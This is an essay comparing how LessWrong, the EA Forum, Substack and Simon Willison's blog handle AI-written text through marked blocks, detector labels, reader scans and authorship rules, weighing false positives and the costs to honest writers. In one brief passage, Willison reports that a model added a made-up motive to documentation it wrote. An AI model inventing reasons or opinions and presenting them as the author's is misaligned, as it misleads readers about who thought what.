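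An author who followed this rule would understand her post and stand behind it, which is much of what readers want to know. But readers couldn't tell whether she had followed it, or even whether she had used a model. Moderators couldn't watch her check the text either, but they could see its style, and the rule also banned the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that this clause had amounted to a ban on model text, which they enforced mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. Style was also a poor guide to whether an author had checked her post, since moderators could reject a carefully checked post that still sounded like ChatGPT and accept an unchecked one whose author had told the model to avoid that style.

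### Marking the passages a model wrote

Since March 2026, LessWrong has required authors to put a model's text in a separate block with the model's name at the top. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* applies this rule to text a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and to human text that a model substantially edited. Authors don't need a block for human text that a model lightly edited, or for facts and arguments that they found with a model's help but wrote up themselves. They can keep a useful term that the model suggested, but not whole phrases.

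The moderators wanted to end the uneven enforcement, and they agreed with TsviBT that a post should be its author's testimony. Unlike a label on the whole post, a block shows readers exactly which sentences the author didn't write. To catch unmarked model text, the moderators began using automatic detection and rejection for established users, as they already did for newcomers.

Many readers had trouble seeing the blocks. The announcement included one by Claude, in a slightly different font, and some readers thought only its first paragraph came from the model. One reader nearly complained that the announcement broke its own rule. Oliver Habryka had made the blocks subtle on purpose, so that curious readers could check a passage's source without constant reminders. Gwern had tried a similar font change for editorial notes and often missed it, even on Gwern's own site.

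Blocks also don't suit text that a person and a model wrote together. Neel Nanda's dictated posts, for example, mix his words with Gemini's, so there is no boundary to mark. He said that if he'd had to label several of his popular posts, he would have broken the rule or published them elsewhere. The moderators accepted the posts, partly because the detector wouldn't have flagged them. This was sensible, but the written rule covers model text that a person then edits, and the footnote on what counts as "substantially" edited reads "We'll know it when we see it." Authors therefore have to guess how the moderators will apply the rule.

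### Labeling whole posts

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, its moderators Tremlett and Francis (2026) rejected a ban on using models because some writers find them very helpful for getting their ideas across. They also didn't want to leave the matter to readers' votes, because many generated posts looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, and readers lost a lot of time finding this out.

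From May 2026 the Forum required authors to put a notice at the top of a post if a model had written large parts of it. Self-reporting failed in two ways. Some authors who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added notices they didn't need. Others posted low-effort generated text under a notice saying that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. Tremlett and Francis give no figures for either problem, but the second does readers more harm. A careless author can write "I edited this and stand by it" as easily as a careful one, so the statement can't, in Spence's terms, separate them.

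Since 3 July the Forum has scanned every new post with Pangram and either left it unlabelled or labelled it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators use broad bands so that the labels don't depend on exact scores, and they expect some posts with a little AI writing to go unlabelled. Authors can check a draft's label in advance and dispute it afterwards, but they no longer have to disclose AI use. The labels give readers an estimate that authors can't easily falsify, but it covers only the wording. An honest disclosure could also have told readers what the author had checked.

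An author who writes without AI is unlikely to get one of these labels by mistake. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader counts about 15 to 20 new posts a day, or roughly 6,000 a year. Even if people wrote all of them without AI, Pangram's own estimate of one false positive in 10,000 would mean fewer than one wrong label a year. At a false-positive rate of 1%, there would be about 60.

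### Letting readers check

On 21 July 2026, Substack introduced a scanner that lets readers check posts and comments for AI-written text. Readers can scan anything of more than 100 words published since the launch, and Pangram estimates how much of it a model wrote. Only the person who asks for the scan sees the result, according to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*. Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, said the problem was a mismatch between what readers expect and what they get (McPhee, 2026, *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*).

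A reader who suspects nothing won't scan a post, so she learns less than she would on the EA Forum. But the scan result doesn't put off other readers before they start reading. Substack also says scans don't affect how widely it shows a post.

Some writers still called the tool a witch hunt. 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a 'Witch Hunt'* quotes Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter, who fears that a single false accusation could ruin a writer's reputation. Her worry is more serious on a large platform than on the EA Forum, since the same error rate would produce 100 wrong flags per million human texts scanned. Writers can dispute a result or turn off scanning for a post. Substack at first required them to scan the post before turning scanning off, but dropped this requirement within days. When scanning is off, readers see that detection is unavailable, and some will take that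 as an admission of AI use.

Substack itself quotes a more basic objection from Monica Hebert, a 70-year-old who writes with AI. She argues that a detector can't show who had the original thought, rejected the first version or changed the argument.

Writers can answer this objection with a "How I make this" statement, which readers see when they scan a post. One writer says they always write the first draft themselves and use AI for editing, background material and testing ideas. Another, whose first language isn't English, says that AI "shapes the prose, never the substance". If these statements are true, readers learn far more from them than from a percentage. But nobody checks them, and the EA Forum's experience suggests that some will be false.

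### A rule about opinions and "I"

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, has a simpler rule for his own blog. If text expresses an opinion or uses "I", he wrote it. He lets models proofread his posts and write documentation for his software, but he removes any opinions or reasons they add. One example he gives is "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain", a harmless-sounding sentence that states a motive the model made up.

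This rule focuses on the sentences whose source readers most need to know. The colleague could let a model list the supplier's prices, but she would have to say in her own words that the risk of losing records is acceptable or that a result surprised her. A forum would struggle to enforce it, because detectors can't reliably identify who wrote a single sentence. The rule works on a personal blog if readers already trust the author.

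### Four cases

The table shows how each rule would apply to four ways of working with a model. It assumes an established user, since LessWrong is stricter with newcomers. The entries for the EA Forum and Substack are estimates, because they depend on how Pangram classifies the text.

| Rule | Model cleans up dictation | Model corrects a non-native writer's grammar | Model expands bullet points into an essay | Author restates a model's argument in her own words |
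|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2025 | Allowed if she vouches for it | Allowed if she vouches for it | Allowed only after substantial work | Allowed if she has verified and understood it |
| LessWrong, 2026 | No block if the editing is light | No block if the editing is light | Block | No block |
| EA Forum, July 2026 | Could go either way | Probably no label | Probably "Mostly" or "~Entirely" | Almost certainly no label |
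| Substack, July 2026 | Could go either way | Probably a low AI percentage | High AI percentage, if anyone scans it | Low AI percentage |
| Willison | Allowed if the wording stays the author's | Allowed | Not allowed for opinions or "I" | Allowed |

The rules are least predictable for dictation. Habryka called it "a completely different use-case" that he hadn't considered when writing the rule, and said that dictated text needs no block if the later editing is light. The head of the EA Forum team praised a post about animal welfare technology whose two authors had spoken their detailed thoughts to a model, which turned them into prose. The ideas were theirs, but a detector can't measure how much they said aloud.

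Whether detectors label a non-native writer's text "AI" depends largely on whether the model corrects his sentences or replaces them. In Saha and colleagues' tests, detectors seldom gave that label to carefully polished text. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, is therefore too pessimistic about careful polishing when it reports that detectors give similar labels to text a model wrote from scratch and to human text it translated or polished. The Polish engineer does run that risk if he has a model translate his post, because almost none of the English wording would be his, even though every idea would be.

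All the rules are strictest about text that a model has expanded from bullet points, usually with good reason. But the EA Forum's list of recommended uses includes going back and forth with a model to turn spoken thoughts into bullet points, then an essay, then bullet points again. A writer who does this might question every claim and still get the same label as someone who pasted three bullet points into a model and posted the result.

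If the colleague rewrote a model's case for the new supplier in her own words, her post would comply with every rule and carry no block or label. The engineer's translated post might carry the EA Forum's strongest label. A reader who used the labels to judge whose thinking she was reading would be wrong about both authors.

### Borrowed thinking

Brad West objected to the EA Forum's policy in May. He argued that a rule about drafting misses people who accept a model's mistaken research or reasoning and write it up by hand, but catches people who check the reasoning carefully and let the model do the drafting. Another user, Nick Laing, replied that the quality of the reasoning was only half of what mattered to him. He also wanted to know that he was talking to a person "without an AI in between", and he thought votes could deal with bad research.

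Laing's reply defends labels well for readers who want what he wants, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the author worked out her own argument. Votes aren't a dependable check on research either. LessWrong's moderators featured a post about solar storms that had been researched partly with language models. A reader then showed it to an expert, who said that the plasma physics was mostly wrong. One moderator accepted that it contained more errors than he would have wanted, but thought that the main argument probably survived and that blaming the use of models missed the point. People made such mistakes before they had models, so the case doesn't prove that a model was at fault, but it does show that neither a rule about wording nor a popular vote guarantees that anyone has checked the content.

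An author who has to restate a model's argument is less likely to let a doubtful claim pass than one who only approves a draft, but she can still paraphrase the argument without testing it.

One LessWrong user proposed flagging facts that a model produced and nobody independently verified. This would be more useful than a label on the wording, although it relies on careless authors to report what they didn't check. A commenter on the EA Forum suggested publishing the conversation with the model, so readers could see who first raised an argument and who objected to it. Few readers would finish a long transcript, and an author could leave out an earlier conversation, but the transcript would be good evidence if someone challenged her.

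### What labels cost good writers

A label such as "Mostly AI-written" covers both text made from an hour of careful dictation and text made from a one-line prompt. Nanda said that, as a reader, he would expect a marked block to be slop and skip it, and that he would have preferred a range of labels showing how much the author had used a model. The EA Forum has a range of three labels, but they show how much of the wording came from a model, not how much work the author did.

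This can put off people with something to say. In a comment on the complaint about generated posts on the EA Forum, one user who worked more than 60 hours a week wrote that they often had to choose between developing an idea with a model and not posting at all. They said the hostility to AI text had deterred them from sharing ideas and made them feel alienated from a community they had belonged to for about six years. Nobody knows how many others have stopped posting for similar reasons. Laing is willing to lose some "OK/Good contributions" to keep human voices on the Forum, but the people who stop contributing may mainly be those who are busy or who find it hard to write in English.

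Notices can also make posts worse. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that authors might choose a less effective way of working just to avoid a notice at the top. Toby Tremlett answered that he had partly meant to make AI drafting slightly less attractive, and doubted that posts would often suffer. Cotton-Barratt's worry is reasonable given the disclosure penalty. But leaving out a notice can also hurt honest users of AI. Another commenter argued that readers who recognise machine prose with no explanation will assume it is spam, which is a shame if a non-native speaker only wanted a translation.

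The detector's score matters most for newcomers, because they have no track record to offset a bad one. Richard, a new LessWrong user, asked the moderators in an open letter for "quality control, not a purity test". He accepted that they should reject posts that were blatantly generated or that the detector scored at 95%, but he thought an informative post was worth seeing even if its author had used AI. Judging quality would be fairer to such authors, but it would take moderators much longer than running a detector, and these rules exist largely because moderators are short of time.

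### Have the rules worked?

The only published measurements of what such rules achieve seem to be LinkedIn's figures on how many people see what it classes as slop. Tremlett and Francis call Pangram "remarkably accurate", but that is the moderators' impression, which they presumably could not check against an independent record of how authors had written their posts.

Complaints on the EA Forum continued after the labels arrived. The daily reader who counted the new posts wanted the Forum to delete those that were wholly generated, or at least show the label in the list of all posts. The label appeared only on the post, so the reader didn't see it until after puzzling over the title and clicking. The head of the Forum's team replied that moderators already move some poor posts off the front page, but was unsure that any clear rule against AI-written posts would work, because people use models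 in such different ways. Showing the label earlier would save readers time, but it would also lead more of them to skip good dictated posts.

Text from some models may become easier to detect. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that Claude now adds a watermark to text it generates. The watermark could settle some disputes about who wrote a sentence, but it won't show that an argument came from Claude if a person restates it in their own words.

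The EA Forum could test its labels by hiding them from a random half of its readers for a month. It could ask both groups how well a post's author understood the subject, then ask the author a few follow-up questions. Readers who saw the labels would probably rate some authors lower, but the labels would be useful only if those readers also predicted more accurately which authors could answer.
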